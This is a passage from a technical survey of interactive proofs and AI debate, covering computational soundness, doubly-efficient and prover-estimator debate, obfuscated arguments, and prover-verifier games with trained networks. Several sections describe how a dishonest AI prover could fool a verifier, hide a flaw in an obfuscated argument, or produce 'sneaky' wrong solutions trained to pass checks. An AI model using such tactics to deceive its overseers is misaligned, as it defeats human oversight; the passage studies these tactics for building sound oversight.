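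The verifier locks a random bit in a safe and gives the safe to the prover. The prover must hand back a different safe with a bit inside. Then the verifier reveals the combination of its safe, the prover reveals the combination of its own, and the verifier accepts if the two bits match. An honest prover has a key to the verifier's safe and can always match the bit. A cheater without the key has to guess, so it succeeds with probability 1/2. The safes stand for encrypted messages, which a prover with limited computing power can't read without the key.

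Now two verifiers play at once. The cheater gives the first verifier's safe to the second and the second's to the first. When the verifiers reveal their combinations, the cheater can open both safes. Both verifiers accept whenever their bits are equal, so the cheater still succeeds with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4.

Goldreich's theorem about parallel copies still holds here, but it concerns the best prover with unlimited computing power. That prover can decrypt the bit and win a single copy with certainty, so its chance of winning two copies is 1 × 1 = 1. The theorem gives no information about weaker provers.

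For any chosen number of parallel copies, Bellare and colleagues constructed a protocol whose error stays above a constant. Pietrzak and Wikström (2012), in *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited*, constructed a single eight-round argument whose error stays above a constant for every polynomial number of copies. Both results depend on common cryptographic assumptions.

Running an argument several times in sequence still reduces the error. Parallel repetition also does if the protocol has only three messages or the verifier's coins are public. For other protocols, Haitner modifies the verifier so that in each of the m rounds it stops and accepts with probability 1/(2m). The verifier still reaches the end at least half the time, so an error of 1/2 rises to at most 3/4. Haitner proves that parallel copies of the modified protocol do reduce the error, though more slowly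 than for proofs. The proof turns a cheater against many copies into a cheater against one, which requires simulating how the conversation might continue without knowing the real verifier's secrets. Early stopping helps because a verifier that has stopped sends no more messages to simulate.

### Who is bounded?

When a paper mentions a "polynomial-time prover", the reader has to check whether it means the honest prover or the cheater. Limiting the honest prover makes a theorem stronger, because true claims can then be proved with a feasible amount of work, while limiting the cheater makes it weaker, because a more powerful cheater might succeed. The size of the limit also matters, and it can apply to something other than time, such as the cheater's oracle queries, which Barbara and colleagues limit.

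The July 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues calls all four of its main protocols "doubly-efficient", but only two are sound against cheating provers of any computing power.

| Theorem | Setting | Honest prover | Cheating prover | Soundness error | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | robust, one level of oracle calls | polynomial time | unlimited | 2^(−σ) | none |
| 4.5 | robust, several levels | polynomial time | unlimited | 2^(−σ) | none |
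| 4.10 | robust, any number of levels | polynomial time | polynomial time | 1/2 | collision-resistant hashing |
| 5.4 | low-degree oracle | polynomial time | polynomial time | negligible | the problem SIS is hard |

The short integer solution (SIS) problem is to combine given random vectors, using small integer coefficients that are not all zero, so that they sum to zero modulo a given number.

The third protocol uses a hash root instead of the second protocol's checksums to fix the prover's list of queries and answers, and it uses Kilian's protocol instead of the statistically sound checks. In return, the verifier's time no longer depends on the depth of the computation.

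The third protocol also needs more from Kilian's protocol than soundness. Many lists have the same root, so even when the claim is false, there is probably a list that fits the root and makes the computation accept. Proving that such a list exists would therefore not show that the claim is true. The verifier needs to know that the prover has such a list, and Kilian's protocol guarantees this because someone who restarts a successful prover often enough can extract the list from it.

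The error of 1/2 is much larger than 2^(−σ), but it reflects a choice of constants. The verifier checks 2/ε oracle answers chosen at random, and if more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, it misses all the false ones with probability at most 1/e², about 14%. Chen and colleagues round this up to 1/3 and then 1/2 to cover the negligible terms. With 5/ε checks, the probability of missing them all is at most about 0.7%.

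### When the cheater is a future AI system

In a 2023 lecture at MIT, Kalai said of powerful provers that "every machine is bounded", and that includes AI models. Finding a collision for a 256-bit hash by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts. A computer making 10^21 attempts per second would need about 11 billion years, and one a million times faster would still need 11,000. A designer who wants a larger margin can use longer hashes.

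The main worry is therefore a new method rather than a faster computer, because computational soundness requires that no efficient attack exists, including attacks nobody has thought of. The evidence for this is that able people have searched for decades without finding one, which is weaker evidence when the prover may be better at mathematics than they are. The assumption that factoring large numbers is infeasible seemed equally safe, and it still holds for today's computers, but Peter Shor found in 1994 that a sufficiently large quantum computer could factor them quickly. Nobody knows a comparable quantum attack on SIS or on good hash functions.

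The date of a breakthrough in finding collisions also matters. In an interactive argument, the verifier chooses a fresh hash key and the cheater has to find a collision before the conversation ends, so a method discovered ten years later can't change the verdict. A one-message proof lacks this protection unless someone recorded when it was made, because anyone with the method can forge a proof that looks old. The verifier wouldn't notice a successful attack, because a forged proof passes the same checks as an honest one.

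Statistical soundness removes the worry about collisions, but only if the prover can't predict the verifier's coins. Most computers produce "random" bits by running a program on a short secret seed, and the belief that nobody can predict those bits is itself a computational assumption. An AI prover that could predict them would know the questions in advance, and the sum-check protocol would fail as it did when the prover knew that the first random number would be 5.

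## How much work may a protocol demand of the honest side?

A theorem that allows the honest prover unlimited computing power guarantees only that a convincing strategy exists, not that a model can be trained to carry it out. A truthful model that can't carry it out may fail to prove true claims, and in a debate it may let false ones pass. In the dispute over the number of primes, Bob needs about 2^(n/2) steps to count the primes of up to n bits with the method that Irving and colleagues cite. At a billion steps per second, this takes 13 days for 100-bit numbers and about 40 trillion years for 200-bit ones. If Bob can't finish the count, he has to guess which half is false, and Alice will almost always win with a false total.

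### Proofs from an ordinary computer

A proof system is doubly efficient if the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does far less work than the prover. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced the idea in 2008 as interactive proofs for "muggles", the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books, because the prover no longer needs Merlin's unlimited computing power. Jin (2024), in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, gives the example of a smart watch that sends a computation to a server and has to check the answer without repeating the work.

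Suppose the computation is a layered circuit with the output gate at the top and the input bits at the bottom. Each gate takes two values, a and b, from the layer below and returns 1 − ab. The verifier could ask for the two values that feed the output, then the four that feed those, and so on, but 20 layers down it would need about a million values. If it instead followed one randomly chosen value per layer, it would do little work but would find a single false gate 20 layers down only about once in a million runs.

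The protocol also follows one value per layer, but it first extends each layer to a low-degree polynomial. Two layers that differ in a single gate have polynomials that differ at almost every point, so a lie is no longer confined to one place. The polynomials of neighbouring layers satisfy the equation

upper(z) = sum over all gates g and h of W(z, g, h) · (1 − lower(g) · lower(h)).

Here W is 1 if gate z takes its inputs from gates g and h, and 0 otherwise. To check a claimed value of the upper polynomial, the watch and the server run the sum-check protocol on this sum. At the end the watch needs the values of the lower polynomial at two random points.

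Two values would become four in the next layer, so the protocol merges them into one. Suppose the lower layer has four gates with values 0, 1, 1 and 0, so that its polynomial is u + v − 2uv, and the two points are (5, 10) and (2, 3). The server claims the values −85 and −7. It then sends the polynomial's values along the line through the two points, as a polynomial in one variable:

f(t) = −85 + 120t − 42t².

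The watch checks that f(0) = −85 and f(1) = −7 and picks a random t, say 4. The line is then at (−7, −18), and the only claim left to check is that the layer's polynomial equals f(4) = −277 there. A false f would agree with the true one for at most two values of t. Lund and colleagues used the same trick earlier to merge two claims about permanents.

After the last layer, the remaining claim is about the input, which the watch has, so it can check the claim on its own. For an input of n bits and a circuit with S gates in d layers, the protocol's requirements are as follows.

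- The honest prover's time is polynomial in S.
- The verifier's time is n times a polynomial in d and log S.
- The messages have a total length of d times a polynomial in log S.
- The verifier always accepts a true claim from the honest prover and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/100.

The verifier saves time only if the circuit's depth is much smaller than its size and the wiring is regular enough for the verifier to calculate W without reading the whole circuit. Later protocols by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum instead cover computations that use little memory.

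### Which debaters does the definition limit?

The layer-by-layer protocol needs a polynomial for every gate, and a gate that stands for a question to a person has none. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use competing provers in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate. They define a debate protocol as three programs, A, B and V, that can each consult an oracle O for human judgment. A always argues that x is in L, and B argues that it is not. The protocol has parameters P_time, V_time and q if it meets these conditions.

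- A and B run in time P_time.
- V runs in time V_time and makes q oracle queries.
- **Completeness.** If x ∈ L, then against every opponent B′, with any amount of computing power, A gets V to accept with probability at least c.
- **Soundness.** If x ∉ L, then against B, every opponent A′, with any amount of computing power, gets V to accept with probability at most s.
- The numbers satisfy 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0.

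The time limit P_time applies only to the honest debaters. In each condition the honest program is fixed before the cheater is chosen, so a single honest strategy has to work against every opponent.

A wins with probability at least c when the answer is yes, and B wins with probability at least 1 − s when it is no. Both c and 1 − s are above 1/2, so the debater defending the right answer is always more likely to win. Requiring only c > s would not guarantee this. With c = 0.4 and s = 0.2, a verifier could still tell true claims from false ones by repeating the debate, but a truthful A might lose 60% of its debates, and training on wins and losses would penalize it for telling the truth.

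The protocol is doubly efficient if P_time is polynomial in the input length, V_time grows at most linearly with the lengths of the input and of an oracle query, and q grows more slowly than the input or, ideally, stays constant. People answer the verifier's queries only during training. When the model is in use, users trust A's answer unless B objects, so the answer's reliability depends on B's willingness to object.

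### The cost of checking one step

The first theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues shows that a debate protocol can always correctly decide any problem that a program with an oracle can solve in T steps with S bits of memory. Up to constant factors, the honest debaters need time T log T, and the verifier needs time S log T and a constant number of oracle queries.

The protocol is the familiar debate over midpoints, and the verifier asks a person at most one question, about the single step that remains. Alice only has to run the program once. Bob reruns the disputed part in each round, but that part halves every time. For a program of a million steps, he runs at most about two million steps in total.

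With cross-examination, the verifier's time no longer depends on S. Alice writes out every step of the computation, Bob names one he says is wrong, and the verifier reads only that step and the few earlier steps it depends on. The same method works if Alice first proposes a solution and the program only has to check it.

### When people disagree

Different people may answer the same question differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow O to answer yes with some probability. When a program asks O many questions, Alice could lie slightly about each probability, and an error of 1/T at each of T steps can add up to a large error in the final result.

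The theorem therefore assumes that the program is K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each answer changes by at most δ, the program's probability of outputting yes changes by less than Kδ. The protocol has one round per step.

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, for instance a 3/4 chance that a reader would find a serious flaw in a certain study.
2. Alice asks a fresh copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a fresh copy of Alice for another. They add the two and drop the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
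3. The bit is 1 if the result is at most Alice's probability, as 0.3 is here.
4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability. The verifier then puts the question to many people, and Alice wins only if their answers are close enough to her figure.

The sum is uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither debater can choose the outcome. This removes the problem that Irving and colleagues noted with random steps.

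The verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. By the repetition formula, taking a majority vote over 231 debates brings the error below 1%. The honest debaters need time of order K²T log T, and the verifier makes of order K² queries. The number of queries doesn't depend on the length of the computation, but with the constants in the proof, the verifier asks the disputed question about 20 million times even when K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues didn't try to make these constants small, and their formal proof in the Lean proof checker uses different ones.

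The theorem saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T, which isn't true in the contract example. If a contract with 1,000 passages is acceptable only when every passage is, a change of 0.0001 in each probability can change the result by almost 0.1, so K is about 1,000. K² is then about a million, while asking one person about each passage takes only 1,000 questions. Debate saves work on contracts when people's answers are certain, but this theorem doesn't extend the saving to random answers.

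### Obfuscated arguments

In these theorems, the honest debaters have time to go through the whole computation. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters could also settle questions whose full argument is too long to write out, by exploring only the disputed branch. But a dishonest debater can split a false argument so that both sides know it contains a flaw and neither can find it efficiently.

The standard example uses a number x that is the product of two secret primes with 1,024 bits each. Alice claims that x is prime. Bob knows she is wrong, because the Miller–Rabin test quickly recognizes composite numbers without finding their factors. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob has to pick an interval that does contain one, then a smaller interval inside it, and so on. Finding the factors would mean breaking RSA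 encryption. Bob knows roughly how large they are, but after that he can only guess, and he succeeds with probability below 2^(−1000).

Alice needs no special ability for this, since splitting an interval is easy. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also arose in earlier experiments, which Barnes described in 2020, and think it likely that debaters would sometimes drift towards them.

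Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out an argument that a person could check in full. For x this would be a list of at least 10^300 divisions, so she can't write it. But the requirement also prevents honest debaters from using short arguments. A model that defends a large change to a program would have to supply documentation that answers every possible criticism in advance, instead of explaining only the function that its opponent questions.

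### Estimates instead of challenges

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of answers. Alice then picks a sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this for d levels, and a person judges the last sub-claim.

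Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob says that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he rejects the whole claim while giving each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true. To gain, Alice has to pick a sub-claim for which Bob's estimate is badly wrong. But whichever one she picks is probably true, and then Bob is off by only one percentage point. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error there is about one in 10,000.

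The payments also have to stop a dishonest Bob from rejecting true claims. In each round, his new estimates imply a probability for the current claim, and Alice earns money if that probability differs from his earlier estimate in the direction she named. Bob could try to move gradually towards the truth, so that he is never very inconsistent. The protocol prevents this with a stability condition and rising stakes.

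A step of an argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, sub-answers that are each wrong with probability at most ε lead to a conclusion that is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. Suppose ρ = 4 and Bob's estimate for a true claim is 80 percentage points too low. To stay consistent, he must be at least 20 points off on some sub-claim, and then at least 5 points off one level further down, where the judge can detect the error. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ per round, so after two rounds a 5-point error carries the same penalty as an 80-point error did at the start.

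The two guarantees are not symmetric.

- **Completeness.** If Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is. This holds for all but a small fraction of questions.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob, not too much larger than she is, who holds her average payoff to at most her share of correct answers divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small number η.

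Soundness does not require stability, so an honest Alice may lose her reward if her argument is unstable, but instability does not help a dishonest Alice. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256. If she answers 10% of the questions wrong, Bob can limit her reward to about 0.9/256.

In the soundness proof, Bob's estimates don't have to be accurate, as long as Alice can't tell them from the truth, on average over the questions. The proof starts with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely. If some test that uses Alice's moves can distinguish his estimates from the truth, the proof corrects the estimates in the direction the test indicates. Only a limited number of corrections are possible, so the final Bob makes a limited number of calls to Alice's strategy.

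But each correction needs the true answers, which may take exponential time to find. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. In its list of open problems, the UK AI Security Institute says that the exponential-time step is probably unavoidable in general and asks for natural assumptions that would remove it. The bound on Bob's size is also a problem because it contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims per step. That factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and has 90 digits for 99.

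### An equilibrium with a leader

This Bob depends on Alice's strategy. If she changes it, she may be able to exploit his estimates, so he has to change too. The theorem about training therefore uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader, here Alice, commits to a strategy and the follower, Bob, then chooses the best reply. In every such approximate equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that the players are within ε/ρ^(d+1) of their best payoffs and that Alice's arguments are stable and within her abilities on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions.

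For ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and three levels, this fraction is about one in 25,600, and the theorem then guarantees 95% accuracy. The players' payoffs must be within 0.00004 of the best available, while the last round alone can contribute up to 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice, so that she always faces a near-best reply.

The theorem published in 2025 contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects by using marginal probabilities for the sub-claims instead of conditional ones. In the example with 100 sub-claims, one of which must be false, the last sub-claim has a 99% marginal probability of being true, but its probability conditional on the other 99 being true is 0. Bob now gives one distribution over all combinations of answers, and the debate carries the marginal probability of the chosen sub-claim into the next round.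 The definition of stability also refers to marginal probabilities, so papers that cite the original theorem may describe a different condition.

It is unclear how often real arguments are stable. A conclusion that rests on a majority of many studies can be stable, but a mathematical proof isn't, because one false step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving such steps to a proof checker. They also show that voting over several pieces of evidence can make an unstable argument stable, but only if the pieces are independent, which the protocol doesn't check. For example, an AI system could present ten studies that all draw on the same flawed data. According to the institute's list, most practical computations have at least one unstable point, such as the interpretation of the question, where a mistake spoils everything that follows.

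### Picking a sub-claim at random

Li and colleagues propose a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, applied to these sub-claims must give the answer she claimed. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random for the next level. A person judges the last sub-claim.

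Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published studies support a claim, and the claim counts as true if a majority do. If the claim is false, at most 49 studies support it, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and catch a lie with probability at least 17/66, slightly more than 1/4, without knowing which studies she lied about. If she had said that only 50 studies support the claim, a single lie could be enough to change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of catching it.

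For other rules, Bob solves a linear program to find the best way to choose a sub-claim. He gives the sub-claims weights with the smallest possible sum such that every set of lies that could change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This sum is the fractional block sensitivity of the step, which equals the smallest ρ for which the step is ρ-stable. Bob then picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its weight divided by the sum. In the example, each of the 66 studies has weight 1/17, and the sum is 66/17, or about 3.9.

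Suppose the current claim is false. Alice's lies about its sub-claims form a set that changes the conclusion, so with probability at least 1/ρ Bob picks one of them, and the claim at the next level is also false. Over d levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and depth three, this lower bound is 1/64, while a full search would have to check 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom level. The table shows how the sensitivity changes with the rule and with what Alice says, if every level looks the same.

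| Rule for 99 sub-claims | Said to be true | Lies needed | Sensitivity | Chance of catching a lie at depth three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| majority | 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 1 in 7.8 |
| majority | 80 | 31 | 2.58 | 1 in 17.2 |
| majority | 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 1 in 58.5 |
| majority | 50 | 1 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| all must be true | 99 | 1 | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

If each run catches a lie with probability 1/64, 293 runs catch it with 99% probability. Each run takes at most one human answer, but an honest Alice has to answer 99 questions on each of three levels per run, or at most about 87,000 questions over all the runs.

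Bob no longer needs to know Alice's strategy, and the guarantee holds for every question separately. Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters because it wins whatever the other side does. This is strictly true for Alice whenever she has a suitable argument, since she then wins every run. But Bob needs many runs to be almost certain of catching a lie, and if he could tell which sub-claim was false, he might need only one. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable with this kind of equilibrium than with one in which Bob has to adapt to Alice.

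The protocol doesn't solve the factoring problem. The claim that x has no factor is true only if no interval contains one, so splitting the range of numbers in half at each level gives a sensitivity of 2 per level. With about 2,000 levels, the guaranteed chance of catching Alice is about 2^(−2000).

A second theorem shows that no protocol can do much better on an unstable argument if human judgment is a black box. Li and colleagues assume that every step has sensitivity at least ρ and that all the questions at the bottom are different. They treat Bob and the judge as one checker that sees Alice's whole tree of sub-claims. For any checker that asks m questions, they construct a second set of human answers that reverses the correct conclusion but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. To be right 99% of the time in both cases, the checker must ask at least 0.98 × ρ^d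 questions. In the example with 66 studies, this is 58 questions, compared with 293 for the protocol.

The limit covers Bob's predictions of human answers as well as the questions the judge asks. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge needs only one human answer, but Bob may have to go through all 970,299 claims to find the right question. The theorem therefore limits the honest side's total work, but not how Bob and the judge divide it.

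The limit doesn't apply if the oracle has a known structure, as with the low-degree oracles of Chen and colleagues. Their other condition, robustness, is a special case of low sensitivity, since a computation that tolerates errors in 1% of the answers it receives has sensitivity at most 100. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can use the inner workings of human judgment as the proof of IP = PSPACE uses those of a program, since this would amount to reading the code that produces a person's answers. They suggest looking for weaker assumptions about judgment, or for a way to use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice.

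## What do soundness and completeness mean when the provers and verifiers are trained networks?

In the debate theorems, the judge is a known program and the guarantees cover every opponent. Several research groups have instead trained neural networks as the prover, and usually as the verifier too. They still use the terms completeness and soundness, but often define them with a different probability. Under the classical definition, the claim is fixed and only the verifier's coins are random. With trained networks, the probability may be over the questions in a test set or the random choices in training. For this reason, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* asks whether earlier guarantees bound false acceptance for every prover strategy or only an average error over tasks.

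### A trained prover and a classical verifier

The smallest change is to train only the prover. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model self-proving if it answers a question and then convinces a fixed verification algorithm that the answer is right. A person writes the verifier for one function and proves that it is sound, meaning that for every question, every wrong answer and every prover, however powerful, the verifier accepts with probability at most s. Completeness also has its usual meaning, that some honest prover always convinces the verifier of the right answer. The earlier results about single-prover proofs, such as the effect of repetition, therefore apply unchanged.

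Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A correct answer has a short proof. Suppose the model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18, along with the numbers −1 and 1. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 12 and 18, and that −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6. Any common divisor of 12 and 18 must also divide this sum, so none can be larger than 6. No wrong answer can pass this check, so s = 0 however the model was trained.

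Training affects a different quantity, which Amit and colleagues call Verifiability. This is the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer to a question drawn from a given distribution. It is an average over questions, and researchers have to estimate it on a test set. If Verifiability is β, the model answers at least a fraction β − s of questions correctly, because wrong answers can contribute at most s to the acceptance rate. With β = 96% and s = 1%, the model is right at least 95% of the time.

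Such a model can be trained by imitating conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier, or by reinforcement learning with a reward whenever the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues prove that imitation converges under assumptions such as convexity, which neural networks don't satisfy. Papernotes' third-party summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* reports a Verifiability of 96% on the divisor task for a model trained on annotated conversations. The paper was later published under the title *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

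Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. This training doesn't automatically provide the worst-case guarantee. In mathematics, for example, the reward program often just compares the model's answer with a stored one, and a user's new question has no stored answer.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) also keeps the verifier fixed, but defines soundness and completeness without probability. Its models write programs, and a tool such as Verus translates each program and its specification into logical conditions for an automatic solver. The verifier is sound if every program it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct program. This completeness is stricter than that of an interactive proof, which only requires that some prover succeed. If the solver fails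 on a correct program, the verifier is incomplete, even if it would accept a rewritten version.

### Why the verifier has to choose first

Nobody can write a fixed verifier for most of the questions people ask, so some researchers train one. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reward the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and the prover for getting a "yes", even when the correct answer is no. The prover sends a single message. Completeness means that some prover leads the verifier to the right answer on every input. Soundness means that no prover gets a "yes" on any input whose answer is no. These definitions involve no error probability, so the protocol resembles an NP proof.

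The classical definition fixes the verifier's program before the input and the prover are chosen. Anil and colleagues show that a training game needs a similar order. They compare eight games, which differ in when each player chooses its strategy and when the players learn the input.

If the verifier sees the input before it chooses a strategy, it can choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that input, and it never learns to check anything.

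If the prover chooses its strategy first, it does best by revealing nothing. Suppose half the claims are true, and the prover's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the verifier accepts. If the prover's messages let the verifier tell true claims from false ones, this probability falls towards 0 on false claims and the penalty grows without bound. If the messages carry no information, the verifier accepts half the time and the penalty is only 0.69 per claim.

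If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, a sound and complete protocol is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. But there is also a useless equilibrium, in which the verifier ignores all messages and the prover has no reason to send good ones.

Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier chooses its strategy first and the input comes later, the players have a complete and sound protocol exactly when they are in a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. The theorem assumes that at least one available verifier is perfect, and it doesn't show that training will find the equilibrium.

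### Average loss and worst-case loss

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) found in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that this result depends on its restrictions, which include a prover that uses no randomness. Without these restrictions, an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system for some problems. They define validity in the classical way, requiring the completeness error ε_c and the soundness error ε_s to sum to less than 1.

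Ordinary training minimizes average loss, which can favour an invalid verifier. Suppose verifier A always accepts one kind of false claim, which makes up 0.1% of the inputs, and never errs otherwise. Verifier B errs with probability 1% on every input. A has the lower average error, but only B is valid, because A is wrong every time on some claims.

Hammond and Adam-Day therefore give the verifier a loss that adds its worst error on any true claim to its worst error on any false one. The prover's objective is to make the first error small and the second large. For problems that have a valid proof system, they prove that a prover and verifier form a valid proof system exactly when they are in an approximate equilibrium led by the verifier. The theorem allows many rounds of conversation, and they prove similar results for two separated provers.

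A finite data set doesn't reveal the worst error over all inputs. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which minimizing the average error is enough, and suggest adding a third player that searches for the inputs on which the verifier does worst. Their experiments leave out some of these methods.

Later theory on learned verifiers includes a case in which soundness holds for every input. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) considers a learner that sees only examples of correct reasoning and has a finite list of candidate verifiers, one of which is right. The learner can discard every candidate that rejects an example, then accept only reasoning that all the remaining candidates accept. It never discards the right verifier, so it never accepts incorrect reasoning. It may reject correct reasoning, but with 1,000 candidates and 100,000 examples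 it does so less than 0.4% of the time, averaged over both new problems and possible training sets. This bound grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so it is useless for neural networks, which have astronomically many possible settings.

### How hard did anyone try to cheat?

Researchers can't test a trained verifier against every prover, so they measure how well it resists particular attacks.

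Anil and colleagues used small images that each contain one plus-shaped pattern, either red or blue. The prover always claims that the plus is blue and sends the verifier a location to look at, because the verifier can process only part of the image. After training, they froze the verifier and attacked it by training the prover further and by optimizing the messages directly for each image. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected 99% to 100% of the false ones. A second verifier, whose prover was always trained to help it answer correctly, rejected none of the false claims.

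In the results tables, the figure for false claims is labelled "precision" (the share of accepted claims that are true) in the column heading but "specificity" (the share of false claims rejected) in the captions. Specificity fits the reported figures, because precision can't be 0 for a verifier that accepts every true claim. One minus the specificity is the measured counterpart of the soundness error. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that false proofs that would fool the verifier may exist but be hard to find.

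Hammond and Adam-Day ran a more realistic experiment, in which the verifier has to decide whether a Python program does what its description says. For each coding challenge, they took two human solutions and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into one of them. The median bug changed only seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini played the verifier. They trained both models for eight rounds. The protocols with several rounds of questions raised test accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone, whether they used one prover or two.

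To estimate worst-case performance, they ran each test item ten times and counted the items on which the verifier was wrong every time. The protocol with two separated provers did best. But this measure detects only very bad failures. A verifier that is wrong 80% of the time on some program is wrong on all ten runs only 11% of the time, so the count would usually miss that program. The test also used the provers from training, rather than new ones trained to beat the frozen verifier.

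Part of the interactive protocols' advantage over the lone verifier may come from the training method. It kept only the runs in which the verifier guessed right, which made a verifier that rarely accepted programs accept them even less often. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the guesses with the true answer during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate. The average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little, rising for some and falling for others, but all of them had fewer items on which they failed ten times out of ten.

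In Hammond and Adam-Day's other experiment, networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were isomorphic. Only the protocol in which the verifier questions a single prover improved on the baseline, and its verifier became almost perfect. In that protocol, the verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. It can't do this when the prover sends one message and the verifier sends none. Hammond and Adam-Day repeated training with ten random seeds, and their error bars show how much the results vary between runs. They don't measure how the verifier would do against a prover that is better at cheating.

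*Trust but Verify* (2026) uses language models as prover and verifier without training them for the task. It measures whether the answers the verifier accepts are right more often than those it rejects, and makes no formal claim of soundness. The difference in accuracy almost disappears on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, where the verifier doesn't know enough to judge the answers.

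### Solutions that a weaker model can check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the game to make a model's solutions easier for people to check. The verifier scores worked solutions to school maths problems. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and gets the top score each time, so it depends partly on the prover's ability. Soundness means that no prover from the same family of models can get a score above 0 for an incorrect solution. A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right, even if its reasoning contains a mistake.

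One theorem shows that soundness and completeness hold if and only if the game is at an equilibrium led by the verifier, provided that the provers may be any deterministic functions. Kirchner and colleagues note that language models are neither deterministic nor able to represent every function. The theorem also puts no limit on the verifier, which could answer every question correctly without a prover. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how a weak verifier can check a stronger prover.

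The experiment used models from the GPT-4 family, with a verifier pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. In each round, the researchers first trained a verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using samples from earlier provers. Then they trained the prover in two roles, rewarding it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The sneaky solutions became training data for the next verifier.

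Kirchner and colleagues then trained new provers only to cheat, using three reward rules. They compared verifiers by the number of training steps a cheater needed to succeed. For two of the rules, success meant that at least 95% of the cheater's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. After the first round of training, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Attacks on verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute kept succeeding until the fifth round.

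Soundness for trained networks resembles computational soundness, since it concerns only cheaters with limited resources. But a cryptographic argument comes with a proof that any successful cheater could solve a problem believed to be hard, whereas the evidence for trained networks is that a few attacks failed within a fixed budget. Training also depends on the verifier's size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, while one as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds.

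In the main human test in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They gave 15,983 usable judgments after the researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance. As training went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. Another model, trained only to get the right answer, solved more problems, but its solutions were hard to check, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them. Training for legibility achieved only half the performance gain of training for correctness alone.

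The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the test doesn't show how well people resist a model that is trying to fool them. The finding that people judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately in later rounds comes from a pilot with ten contractors. They saw the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results.

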